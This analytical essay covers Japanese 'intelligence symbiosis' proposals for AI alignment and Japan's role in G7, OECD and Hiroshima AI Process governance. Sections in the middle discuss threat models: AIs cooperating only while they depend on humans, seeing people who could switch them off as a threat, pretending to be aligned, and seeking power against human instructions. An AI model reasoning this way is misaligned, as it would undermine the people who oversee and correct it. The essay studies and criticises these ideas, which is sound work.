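Taniguchi's work starts from a smaller problem. A person and a robot notice different things about the world and cannot observe each other's internal states, so they need words that mean something to both of them.

Collective predictive coding extends predictive coding, the starting point of Tani's theory, from one brain to a group. The hypothesis is that a community develops shared signs, such as words, that help its members predict what each of them senses. In *System 0/1/2/3*, Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025) treat this as thinking across a society, which is slower than both the fast and slow thinking inside one person.

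The Metropolis-Hastings naming game is a procedure by which two agents could do this. It takes its name from a standard statistical method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Two agents look at the same object. Each has put it in a private category, and each has a current name for it. The speaker proposes a name, s\*, based on its own beliefs. The listener, whose current name is s, accepts the proposal with probability

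r = min(1, P(c | θ, s\*) / P(c | θ, s))

Here c is the listener's own category for the object, and θ is what the listener believes about how names and categories go together. The listener compares how well the new and old names fit its category. If the new name fits at least as well, the listener always accepts it. Otherwise the listener accepts it only some of the time. Afterwards both agents update their beliefs and swap roles.

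Suppose the only names are A and B, equally common overall, and the listener has classed an object as dark. In its experience, 60 per cent of things called A are dark, but only 30 per cent of things called B are. If the listener calls the object A and the speaker proposes B, the listener accepts with probability 0.3/0.6, or one half. It always accepts a change from B to A.

Now suppose the speaker's observations lead it to propose B 80 per cent of the time and A 20 per cent. When the listener's name is A, it switches to B in 40 per cent of rounds (0.8 × 0.5). When its name is B, it switches to A in 20 per cent. If their beliefs stay fixed, the listener will use B two-thirds of the time in the long run. Someone who had both agents' evidence would also give B a probability of two-thirds, since the combined weight is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for B and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for A. The speaker's evidence affects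 how often it proposes each name, and the listener's affects how often it accepts, so the pair combine their evidence without showing it to each other.

The theory describes this as lowering a collective free energy:

F = −log p(X₁, X₂) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | X₁, X₂))

X₁ and X₂ are the two agents' observations. The first term measures how surprising those observations are together, and naming can't change it. The second measures how far q, the pair's shared belief about the name, is from the belief that both sets of observations would justify. Playing the game reduces the second term on average.

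### Sorting circles with a partner

In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person and a computer could do this together. They call the process co-creative learning because neither side's view counts as the correct answer.

The researchers recruited 90 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and analysed data from 69, after excluding those who were inactive or ignored the instructions. Each participant had ten pictures of notched circles from three overlapping groups, which differed in colour, size and the angle of the notch. The participant saw the circles in grey and could judge lightness, size and angle, while the computer received numbers for lightness and colour. Neither had enough information to sort the circles properly alone.

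The pair then played 20 rounds, naming every circle A, B or C in each round, for a total of 200 exchanges. Participants always decided for themselves whether to accept the computer's names. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a computer that used the acceptance formula, one that accepted every name the participant proposed, or one that rejected every name.

These are the average final scores. In the first two rows, 0 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect. The last row measures how closely the computer's names matched those a statistical model chose using both sets of observations, with 1 again a perfect match.

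| | Formula (26 people) | Always accepts (20) | Always rejects (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's names, against the true groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Person's categories, against the true groups | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Computer's names, against the joint model | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The clearest result is in the last row, where the computer that used the formula did much better than the one that rejected every suggestion. The rejecting computer was easy to outperform because it couldn't learn from its partner, and the computer that accepted every suggestion also did much better than it did. The formula and always accepting didn't differ statistically significantly on any measure, so the experiment doesn't show that weighing a partner's suggestions works better than adopting them all. The differences in how well people sorted the circles weren't significant either.

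The formula should help most when a partner is careless or dishonest, since an AI that accepts everything will also accept mistakes. But the researchers told participants to cooperate. Okumura and colleagues suggest testing partners who are only partly reliable.

They also found that people behaved somewhat as the formula predicts. On average, participants accepted about 20 per cent of the names they should never have accepted under the formula, and about 85 per cent of those they should always have accepted, though individuals varied a good deal. The same group had earlier found a similar pattern between pairs of people, and the new result shows that it can also appear when the partner is a machine.

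### Adding the group to the reward

*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) extends the theory from naming things to pursuing goals. It starts from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error and each tries to increase its own reward. It adds a collective regularisation term, an extra part of the objective that pushes the agents towards lower collective free energy. The term depends on the beliefs the group shares, so it can't be divided into a separate score for each agent. Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025), in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy*, use equations from physics to analyse a related effect. In these equations, the shared signs add a potential, a kind of slope that pushes each agent's beliefs in one direction.

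The March 2026 paper's main example of harm is political polarisation, which it attributes partly to algorithms that maximise each user's engagement. If a video service's algorithm learns that outrage keeps people watching, its ordinary reward increases even if users can no longer understand one another. Adding a collective term would presumably reduce that reward as the users' shared understanding broke down.

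The paper advocates plurality rather than universal agreement. It describes plurality as a distribution of shared beliefs with several stable peaks, so that communities with different worldviews could persist and still negotiate with one another. It also proposes social mechanisms, called "gardeners", to build trust.

This is a reasonable goal for a recommendation system, but it doesn't solve familiar alignment problems. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the collective term relative to an agent's own reward. A capable agent could also reduce disagreement by persuading everyone else to believe what suits it. Yusuke Hayashi, an ALIGN director who works on the theory, warned at the second dialogue that language can implant false beliefs as well as spread knowledge. Hayashi also suggested that people might one day use "cognitive warfare" against AIs they couldn't switch off,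 influencing the AIs' shared beliefs much as an election campaign influences voters. A superintelligence would probably be better at this than people.

### Why a stronger partner would keep the bargain

Yamakawa's plan depends on AIs continuing to cooperate when they no longer have to. For the near future, the NAIA paper relies on self-interest, because AI systems need people to supply electricity, repair machines and replace hardware. If an AI estimates its chance of still running in ten years at 99 per cent with cooperation and 80 per cent without it, it has a good reason to cooperate, whatever its values.

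The reason disappears once robots can do the repairs. People might then be the main threat to the AI's survival, because they could still try to switch it off. For this later period, the paper relies on a "benevolent convergence hypothesis", which holds that some advanced AIs may come to value humanity and other life under certain conditions. It says the hypothesis is unproven and lists how to motivate an independent AI among its open questions. Yamakawa and colleagues likewise call convergence on friendly ethics a hope and say it isn't inevitable.

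Symbiosis in nature suggests that such an arrangement could be fragile. Hiro Hamada reviewed the ecology of symbiosis in Japanese slides from April 2026, *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想* ("Sorting out concepts of symbiosis and a design for AI alignment"). Partnerships in nature last when each side can detect and punish cheating. Bean plants, for example, cut the oxygen supply to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen. Partnerships also change with circumstances. Fungi on a plant's roots help it obtain phosphorus, but in soil already rich in phosphorus the plant gains little from them, and they can become parasites. An AI that no longer needs human engineers would similarly gain little from them.

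Hamada concludes that symbiosis needs an immune system, and compares an AI that only pretends to be aligned to a cleaner fish that cheats the larger fish it is supposed to clean. The immune system might also have to restrain AIs that are too helpful, since people can lose their independence to a well-meaning assistant. A bean plant can punish cheating bacteria in its roots because it controls their oxygen supply. If people have no comparable hold over a superintelligence, other AIs would have to punish it, and people would depend on those AIs to stay loyal.

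Yamakawa replies that many AIs with different values would be safer than one. Speakers at the first dialogue compared this with Shinto's "eight million gods". An AI surrounded by others as powerful as itself would have to behave well enough to keep their cooperation. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues hope to find the conditions in which such cooperation is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few cheating AIs that joined the group would do worse than its honest members.

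That could make AIs behave well toward one another without protecting people. Traders can deal honestly with one another for centuries while treating outsiders badly, because outsiders can't hurt them. The AIs might also become less diverse. Hayashi said at the second dialogue that when language models with conflicting opinions talk to each other in simulations, their opinions tend to converge. If the same happened among the AIs in an immune system, they would be less useful as independent checks.

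### What people could offer

Someone at the first dialogue asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AIs. Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from biological societies, which have become robust over a very long time, with plenty of redundancy. The 2024 essay adds human labour, human culture as a source for AI ethics, and records of human skill, such as the games of Go that DeepMind used to train AlphaGo.

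Most of these are valuable only temporarily. AlphaGo's successor learned to play better without any human games. An AI could also copy the lessons of biology and culture once and then no longer need the people who taught them. The essay itself proposes estimating when humans would become unnecessary to a superintelligence.

Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who has long worked on the board game shogi, gave a more cheerful example in the first dialogue. When computers were weak at shogi, people looked down on them and their programmers. Researchers then received threats as computers began to challenge the best players. Now the programs are far stronger than any human, the champion Sota Fujii trains with them on a computer he built himself, and public interest in professional shogi is higher than ever. Matsubara concluded that AI can be both a tool and a partner in symbiosis.

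The example shows that people can adapt well to a machine that is better than they are. But shogi programs don't choose whether to keep helping Fujii, and they have no use for anything he has. Professional shogi survives because people like watching human players, which gives an AI no reason to preserve the players or their audience.

There may be better answers. A superintelligence might be curious about people, or uncertain enough about the future to avoid an irreversible loss. It might also want a reputation for keeping its promises to weaker parties in case it meets something stronger. Nobody knows how much weight it would give these reasons.

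### Whether coexistence needs alignment first

A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment or control first, because otherwise the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto also implies spending more on alignment, and that the coexistence needn't be equal. They described the plan as preparation for a superintelligence that is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned, in which case people might still avoid the worst outcomes, including prolonged suffering on a huge scale.

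The reply defends the 2024 research programme well. If an AI cares a little about people, it could matter a great deal whether they have kept their institutions and some bargaining power. The reply defends the manifesto less well, because the manifesto's announcement does advocate "equal coexistence with AI". It also concedes that some alignment has to succeed, because a wholly indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to negotiate.

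Yamakawa concedes this too in his detailed proposals. The NAIA paper keeps alignment training and monitoring, and treats a ban on large-scale harm as non-negotiable. It argues that very strict rules could give an AI a reason to escape them, while lax ones would let dangerous systems spread. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues would use existing alignment methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, to give systems good starting values, then let the systems develop their own ethics. They also suggest that the way people treat today's AIs could affect how a superintelligence regards humanity. These proposals therefore differ from mainstream alignment mainly on when, and how far, humans should give up control.

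That question is harder than a choice between "control" and "symbiosis" suggests. Engineers would need evidence that a system's good starting values would survive further development. Alignment researchers need the same evidence and don't yet have it.

### Shared words and dangerous goals

Agreeing on what signs mean does little to determine how anyone uses them. A poacher and a game warden can agree on which animal is an elephant and still have opposing goals. Okumura and colleagues accept this, writing that their experiment does not "establish alignment of values or goals". They present the connection to alignment as a hypothesis for later work.

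Shared concepts could still help, because an AI can't respect a wish it misunderstands, and people can't supervise a system whose categories they don't understand. These benefits apply mainly to honest misunderstandings. An AI that understood people very well but had different goals could deceive them more easily.

In other, more worrying work, Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argue mathematically that an ideally intelligent agent would try to maximise its empowerment, meaning the range of actions open to it. At the second dialogue, Hayashi said that such an AI would stop following human instructions and pursue its own ends, so people would need both symbiosis and an immune system. This is close to the standard argument about power-seeking AI, and collective predictive coding doesn't yet explain how to prevent such behaviour.

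Researchers could connect the naming game with safety by giving the two players conflicting interests. They could reward the computer for getting people to misname certain circles, then test whether the acceptance formula protected people or made them easier to mislead.

### Why people hesitated to sign

Yamakawa, in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, says that the meetings began because people had hesitated to sign the manifesto. There were four between July and December 2025. The panel at the first identified these reasons:

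- Some people expect AI to overtake humanity so quickly that there would be no time to build a partnership.
- Matsubara thought that Christian cultures place humans above everything else, which makes symbiosis with AI hard to accept.
- Employees of AI companies may agree privately but can't say so, because their employers describe AI as a tool.
- People instinctively fear meeting something more intelligent than themselves.

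Only the first reason is an argument against the plan. It is a serious one because the NAIA strategy needs a long period in which AIs still depend on people. The other three explain why someone might not agree with a plan that the panel already thought was right. The summary leaves out the doubts about bargaining power and alignment that the manifesto's readers raised. It also comes from the organisers' staff, at an event meant to help people sign with confidence, so hesitant people might have described their reasons differently.

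The panel's suggestions were more practical than its diagnosis. They included making society harder for an AI to attack by improving cybersecurity and preventing a few people or companies from holding all the power. Someone who rejects the idea of symbiosis could support both measures.

### How Japanese the idea is

Researchers in Beijing have reached a similar position without referring to Shinto or robot cartoons. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that imposing human values on a superintelligence won't work, and that people and AIs should shape their values together. Much like Asada, they want AI to develop a sense of self and then empathy. They want this to start while AI is still controllable, with people teaching it as they would a child. They expect superintelligent systems to ask for rights, and say there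 is no guarantee that such systems will live in harmony with people.

Zeng and colleagues differ from Yamakawa mainly in leaving the final decision to humans and setting red lines that AI may not cross. This makes the Chinese proposal more cautious, but Zeng and colleagues have to explain how people would enforce a final decision on a far more capable AI. Hamada criticises the proposal for still aiming at agreement. In Hamada's version of symbiotic alignment, friction between people and AI is a sign of a healthy relationship, and people may need a right to live without AI.

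American researchers have also contributed. *Organic Alignment*, a theory from the American company Softmax, models cooperation among AIs on how cells work together in a body. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues say their framework puts this theory and another earlier one into practice. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, saw the Softmax team demonstrate its work at an artificial life conference in Kyoto, where other speakers also talked about AI and people evolving together.

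In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang borrows a Japanese idea for a quite different proposal, imagining AI as a *kami*, a local spirit that looks after one place and has no ambitions beyond it. Such an AI would be safer than a general superintelligence because its scope is limited, and people outside Japan could adopt the design without believing in *kami*.

Japanese references clearly help some people accept the idea. Matsubara said he agreed to sign the manifesto "almost reflexively", and traced this to watching *Astro Boy* as a child. But similar arguments from China, Taiwan and the United States show that people can make them without that background, and the surveys and experiments only weakly support the manifesto's account of Japanese tradition. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues identify a more distinctive feature of Yamakawa's plan. Unlike the theories they build on, it treats nuclear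 war and engineered pandemics as results of a human tendency to conflict, and would ask friendly superintelligences to manage the technologies involved. That idea seems to come more from Yamakawa's long-standing fear of what people can do to one another than from any Japanese affection for robots.

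## Tracing Japanese influence on international AI governance

Few governments are likely to negotiate over the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, but Japanese officials have brought AI proposals to international meetings since 2016. If Japanese ideas about machines have affected how the world governs AI, the documents from those meetings should contain some trace of them.

### Three kinds of influence

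A country can influence an international agreement in several ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

- It can convene the talks, by putting a subject on the agenda, hosting meetings and keeping the process going. Dates and later texts that credit a meeting are good evidence. Hosts tend to get too much credit, though, so it also matters whether other governments were about to take up the subject anyway.
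- It can shape the text. Similar wording proves little, because almost every AI code asks for transparency and privacy. An unusual phrase or requirement that appears first in a Japanese draft and then in the agreed text is much better evidence. Japan's part in the robot safety standard ISO 13482 meets this test, because Japanese delegates brought test methods and results to the group that wrote it.
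- It can spread a concept, such as a view of what a machine is or why it might be dangerous. The best evidence would be the same idea, with its meaning intact, in documents that Japan did not write.

### The Takamatsu proposal

In April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu for their first meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, proposed that the G7 lead international discussion of guidelines for AI research. A one-page handout from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, listed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans should be able to control AI networks.

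Accounts differ on what the other countries accepted. *Towards AI Network Society*, a set of slides by a ministry official (Tsuchiya, 2018), says they agreed to Takaichi's proposal for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. After the first day, the Japan Times (2016) reported more cautiously that Takaichi's call for further discussion had general support. Both accounts can be true if the ministers agreed to discuss principles without adopting these eight.

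*G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), the transcript of the closing press conference from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, suggests that AI was mainly Japan's subject. Takaichi told reporters that people expected AI to match human intelligence some day. The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who spoke next discussed internet access, data and standards, but not AI. Robots came up only when Takaichi offered to share Japanese research on communication robots for ageing societies.

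On 3 May, three days after the meeting, the White House announced its own review of AI's benefits and risks, which included a workshop on safety and control. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work, was already planning to study digital technology, including AI. Japan was the first to bring AI to the G7, which would probably have taken up the subject within a few years anyway.

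### What the ministry meant by coexistence

The eight principles came from an expert panel that the communications ministry had set up that February. The summary of its interim report, *AIネットワーク化が拓く智連社会* ("The Wisdom Network Society that AI networking will open up", 2016), came out two weeks before the Takamatsu meeting. The panel expected AI to develop in four stages:

1. Separate AI systems help people.
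2. The systems form networks and coordinate parts of society automatically.
3. AI networks extend people's physical and mental abilities.
4. Humans and AI networks coexist.

The last stage sounds like the symbiosis that Japanese roboticists describe, but in 2016 the Japanese ministry's panel placed loss of control in that same stage. Its table of risks lists AI networks that run out of control, and a "superintelligence", or the arrival of the singularity, that makes human control difficult or impossible. The panel also warned that AI more intelligent than people could unsettle human-centred values.

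The panel's final report, *AIネットワーク化の影響とリスク* ("Effects and risks of AI networking", 2016), describes its ideal society as one in which "humans coexist with AI networks", rather than one in which "humans and AI networks coexist". The panel chose this wording because it presents coexistence as something humans do rather than a state of affairs, and the panel wanted people to stay at the centre and use the systems for their own purposes. Its idea of coexistence is therefore much less equal than Yamakawa's.

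The final report also addresses the fear that AI will defeat humanity intellectually and rule it, by pointing out that people still design the systems and make the rules of the games. Alignment researchers would find this a weak answer, because they worry that designers could lose control of a system they had built.

Only part of this thinking reached the other G7 ministers. The handout asked for controllability but mentioned neither coexistence nor superintelligence.

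### From Turin to the G20

The best evidence that Takamatsu mattered comes from the next G7 meeting on the subject, in Turin in September 2017. An annex to the ministers' declaration, which Tsuchiya quotes, refers to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu" and gives the Japanese guidelines as an example of work since then. Italy chaired the meeting and all the members agreed to the wording, so the credit did not come from Japan alone.

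By then the Japanese ministry had published a fuller draft of its guidelines, written specifically for talks at the G7 and the OECD. The draft added a ninth principle, collaboration, which asked developers to make AI systems that could connect and work with one another. *AI R&D Guidelines*, an OECD database entry, gives the draft's aim as a society where "humans live in harmony with AI networks". Foreign negotiators could therefore read about this aim in English in 2017. That October the ministry and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris.

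The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. In a paper on Japanese AI strategy partly funded by the Japanese government, CSIS says that Japan had been actively involved in formulating the principles since 2016, but it does not identify anything in the text as Japan's contribution. The five principles for trustworthy AI cover well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Several match the Japanese list, but they also match most other lists of the time.

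Japan's more unusual principles of user assistance, collaboration and controllability did not become headings in the OECD text. In 2024 the OECD revised its principles to ask that people be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves badly. This is close to what Japan meant by controllability, but by then so many others were worried about control that little of the change can be credited to the Takamatsu handout.

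Japan chaired the G20 in 2019, and in June the group's ministers met at Tsukuba and endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in China, India and other countries outside the OECD. Measured by the population of the countries involved, it was probably Japan's greatest success as a convener, although the OECD had finished the text before the meeting.

Ideas also moved into Japan. In its passage on definitions, the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* refers to draft guidelines by a European Commission expert group. The phrase "human-centric AI" had already appeared in the Turin declaration of 2017. The Japanese document's own slogan, an "AI-Ready Society", appears in neither the OECD principles nor the code the G7 wrote four years later.

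### The Hiroshima AI Process

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders asked their ministers to discuss generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). The ministers finished their work within about six months. According to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, the result has four parts: an OECD report on opportunities and risks, twelve guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, and joint projects on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content.

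The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven voluntary actions. Developers should:

1. identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using outside as well as internal tests
2. look for weaknesses and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do
4. share information about dangers and incidents
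5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
6. protect their systems against theft and attack
7. help users identify AI-generated content, where this is technically feasible
8. invest in research on safety and social risks
9. use AI on problems such as climate change and health
10. help to develop international technical standards
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property

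The twelfth guiding principle concerns the responsible use of AI and is not in the code for developers.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can discover unknown flaws in hospital software. Under the code, it should reduce the danger before release, describe the test in a public report, share its findings with the authorities and other developers, and guard the model against theft. It also should not release the model in a way that poses substantial risks to safety, but the code does not define "substantial", and the company decides for itself whether the risk is low enough.

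### Where the code's wording came from

In July 2023, three months before the G7 published the code, leading American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each commitment has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions, and much of the detail is the same. Under both texts, developers should test whether a system could help someone find and exploit weaknesses in computers, though both note that such abilities can also be useful for defence. Both suggest contests and prizes for people who report flaws. In both, labels on AI-generated content should identify the model that made it but not necessarily the user.

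The G7's actions on risk-management policies, technical standards, and data and intellectual property have no separate counterpart in the American list. The G7 also added some risks, including models that train other models and threats to democratic values. Japan may have proposed some of these additions, but the published text does not show which members did.

The White House had announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct, so borrowing was probably part of the plan. Borrowing also made agreement easier, since, as CSIS observes, the code closely follows policies that all the G7 members already had. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a journal version of the same analysis, calls the wider framework the first policy package the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on for human-centred AI. Seven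 governments and the EU accepted the text within half a year, so it probably contained little that was new to any of them.

A recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists risks from the most capable models in almost the same words as the code. It repeats the code's unusual warning, absent from the American commitments, about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The EU takes part in the G7, so the same officials may have worked on both texts. The shared wording is good evidence that they did or that the Hiroshima text influenced European law, but it is not evidence that the phrase came from Japan.

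### Which Japanese ideas reached the texts

The table compares three Japanese documents with the American commitments and the Hiroshima code. The entries for the 2017 draft cover its stated aim and its nine principles.

| | Interim report, 2016 | Takamatsu handout, 2016 | Draft guidelines, 2017 | US commitments, 2023 | Hiroshima code, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence or harmony with AI | Final stage of development | No | Part of the aim | No | No |
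| Robots | A cause of accidents | No | Only as "actuators or other devices" | Only as "physical systems" | Only as "physical systems" |
| Machine consciousness | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes, including superintelligence | Controllability is a principle | Controllability is a principle | Only models that copy themselves | Only models that copy themselves or train others |

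The idea of harmony with AI appeared in a Japanese draft for foreign negotiators but disappeared after that. Robots, the Japanese technology most familiar abroad, barely appear. The Japanese officials who wrote the early documents did not include machine consciousness.

The last row is more surprising, because the Japanese panel of 2016 explicitly named loss of control, but the code that Japan's G7 presidency produced in 2023 does not. Two days after the G7 leaders welcomed the code, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including Japan's signed a declaration that mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU recital uses the same phrase, so the EU took its wording on the risk that alignment researchers care most about from the British summit rather than the Hiroshima code.

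"Human-centred" language spread widely. The leaders' statement welcoming the code includes the phrase "keeping humankind at the center" (G7, 2023). But European and Italian documents used similar language early on. This language also presents AI as something that serves people, which is very different from the idea of a robot with *kokoro*.

International ethics documents outside the G7 contain more explicit traces of Japanese thought. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, discusses Shinto alongside Buddhism and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. It repeats the popular claim that Shinto helps explain Japan's warmth towards robots, although the evidence for this is poor. The guide's general principles, such as human rights and accountability, would be the same without that claim.

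UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which all the organisation's members adopted, offers weaker evidence of Japanese influence. Its values include the connections between living things, an idea that a reader could link to Shinto but that many other traditions share. It covers relations between people and robots, but it calls for users to be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine that imitates a person or an animal, and it opposes legal personality for AI systems. Neither position fits well with the Japanese AI society's idea of AI as a "quasi-member of society".

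### Researchers who worked with officials

The membership list of the 2016 panel is the clearest link between Japanese researchers and these talks. Its 36 members included Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, who now chairs ALIGN; Yutaka Matsuo, who had helped start the seminars on brain-inspired general intelligence; and Arisa Ema, who studies how people want to divide tasks with machines. Most of the others worked in law, economics or information studies, and none of the well-known humanoid builders took part.

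The list of members does not show who suggested that the panel mention superintelligence. Takahashi may have, since his later paper on the subject drew on Bostrom, but the ministry had also considered the question before the panel met. A 2015 study for the ministry examined the American futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. Most of the study's experts doubted that AI would match people's physical and social abilities by then, though they thought it could surpass people in the longer run. The ministry may have taken the idea from Kurzweil's book rather than from a Japanese laboratory.

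Some of the same people were still involved ten years later. In March 2026, Matsuo spoke at an international meeting on the Hiroshima process in Tokyo, and Ema chaired one of its discussions (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends*, 2026). Researchers have therefore had steady access to the process. But they came from AI and the social sciences, which helps explain why the official texts contain so little about robot minds.

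### What companies report

The code originally had no way to show whether anyone followed it. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop one. After a trial with 20 organisations in 10 countries, the OECD opened a public reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

Organisations answer a questionnaire on seven subjects: identifying risks, managing them and keeping information secure, publishing information about systems, internal governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and using AI for the general good. The answers go on an OECD website, where customers, journalists and competitors can compare them.

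*Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP, lists the first 17 reports, published on 22 April 2025. Five came from the American companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and seven from Japanese companies, including NEC, NTT and Preferred Networks. One came from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. None came from Meta or any Chinese developer. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached 25.

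The OECD analysed the early reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). It found that organisations tested for risks in various ways, but that watermarks and similar ways of marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some of the larger companies. These findings show where practice differs from the code. However, the reports are the companies' own accounts, and companies that volunteer to answer are probably more careful than those that don't.

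To show that the code changed anything, researchers would have to find companies that adopted a practice because they had signed up to it. Some reported practices clearly have other origins. Anthropic, for example, uses the framework to report on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023, before the code existed.

### The Friends Group and its plan

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the process, including those outside the G7. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, and had 66 by March 2026. A Partners' Community has 38 companies and organisations.

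Joining requires very little of a government, so attendance is a better measure of interest than membership. Thirty-four of the 66 members took part in the Tokyo meeting of March 2026, nine of them at ministerial level. Takaichi, who had made the original proposal in Takamatsu, sent a message as prime minister.

The meeting produced an action plan for the following year, Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), which is also voluntary. Some of its projects could make the code more useful:

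- Japan and Singapore will compare the code with Southeast Asia's guide to AI governance.
- Thailand and the OECD will test a set of policy tools with officials from the region.
- The World Bank and the Japanese communications ministry will run AI courses in Japan for members.
- Singapore will lead a session on the risks of AI agents.
- SaferAI, a European non-profit, will hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI.

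Several other entries describe work that organisations were already doing. Autodesk reports that it has published over 40 "transparency cards" for its products, and Anthropic reports that it maintains a website with safety evaluations. The plan contains no joint tests of models and no commitment to stop a dangerous release. Apart from SaferAI's workshop, little in it relates to catastrophic risk.

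The training courses may matter more than they seem to, because a small country that learns about AI policy in Tokyo may later write rules that resemble Japan's, though this influence would take years to show. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists similar programmes with India, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and Africa, and gives promoting the expansion of Japan's AI business abroad as another reason for them.

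### Loss of control returns in 2026

In international work on AI safety, Japan has mostly joined processes that others began. It has taken part in all the AI summits since Bletchley, and at Seoul in 2024 it joined a ministerial statement that warned of systems able to evade human oversight. It set up its AI safety institute, J-AISI, soon after the first summit and was a founding member of the international network of such institutes.

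Some Japanese politicians now discuss the risk more directly than the Hiroshima code does. Masaaki Taira, a former minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, spoke at a conference near Tokyo on 12 June 2026. Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), the host's account of the speech, reports that he named four risks too large for any one country to handle: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve on their own, and the loss of human control, which it calls "the ultimate danger". Taira wanted international rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons and insisted that China take part.

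Taira's speech is evidence against the claim that Japanese leaders do not worry about the dangers of AI, but it is only one politician's speech, and the summary comes from the organisation that invited him. He was no longer a minister, so he was not announcing government policy. He also said that Japan had chosen to be the most AI-friendly country in the world and to avoid the EU's stricter approach, but argued that this openness did not mean ignoring the dangers.

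Taira's proposal fits poorly with the process he cited as Japan's contribution. Rules on nuclear weapons rely on treaties and inspections, which the Hiroshima code lacks. CSIS considers it an advantage that the G7 consists of democracies, which can agree on human rights as well as safety. But China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Friends Group. If he is right that rules without China would be unbalanced, the G20, where Japan obtained Chinese support for AI principles in 2019, might be a better place to start.

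In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

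Japan's earlier commitments are closer to the Paris Call. The Hiroshima code already calls for outside testing and sharing information about incidents, and Japan and France agreed in April 2026 to cooperate on AI safety. Japan has also supported UN work on AI, including the resolution that set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Independent oversight would go well beyond the voluntary measures Japan has promoted abroad. Its support for these earlier, weaker measures suggests how it might respond to each appeal, but does not commit it to either.

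### Whether Japan is a bridge

CSIS thinks Japan is well placed to connect different regulatory systems. Japan is the only Asian member of the G7 and gets on reasonably well with both Washington and Brussels. It can't set standards through the size of its AI companies, as the United States can, or through regulation, as the EU can, so it has concentrated on getting others to agree on a common core of principles. That way, a company doesn't face completely different demands in each country. CSIS finds that Japanese strategy documents put "international contribution" first in their chapters on AI risk, ahead of risks at home.

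Although the code is not law, CSIS suggests that companies could write it into contracts, courts could consult it when deciding whether a developer had been careless, and governments could copy parts of it into legislation. The EU recital shows that at least the use in legislation is realistic.

CAIDP is less satisfied, although it belongs to the Partners' Community. In June 2025 it welcomed the first company reports but argued that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection. It asked the G7 for enforceable rules, including a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control. In 2023 the White House had similarly described the American commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. Japan's government now seems to partly agree, since the bill its panel outlined in November 2026 would add penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

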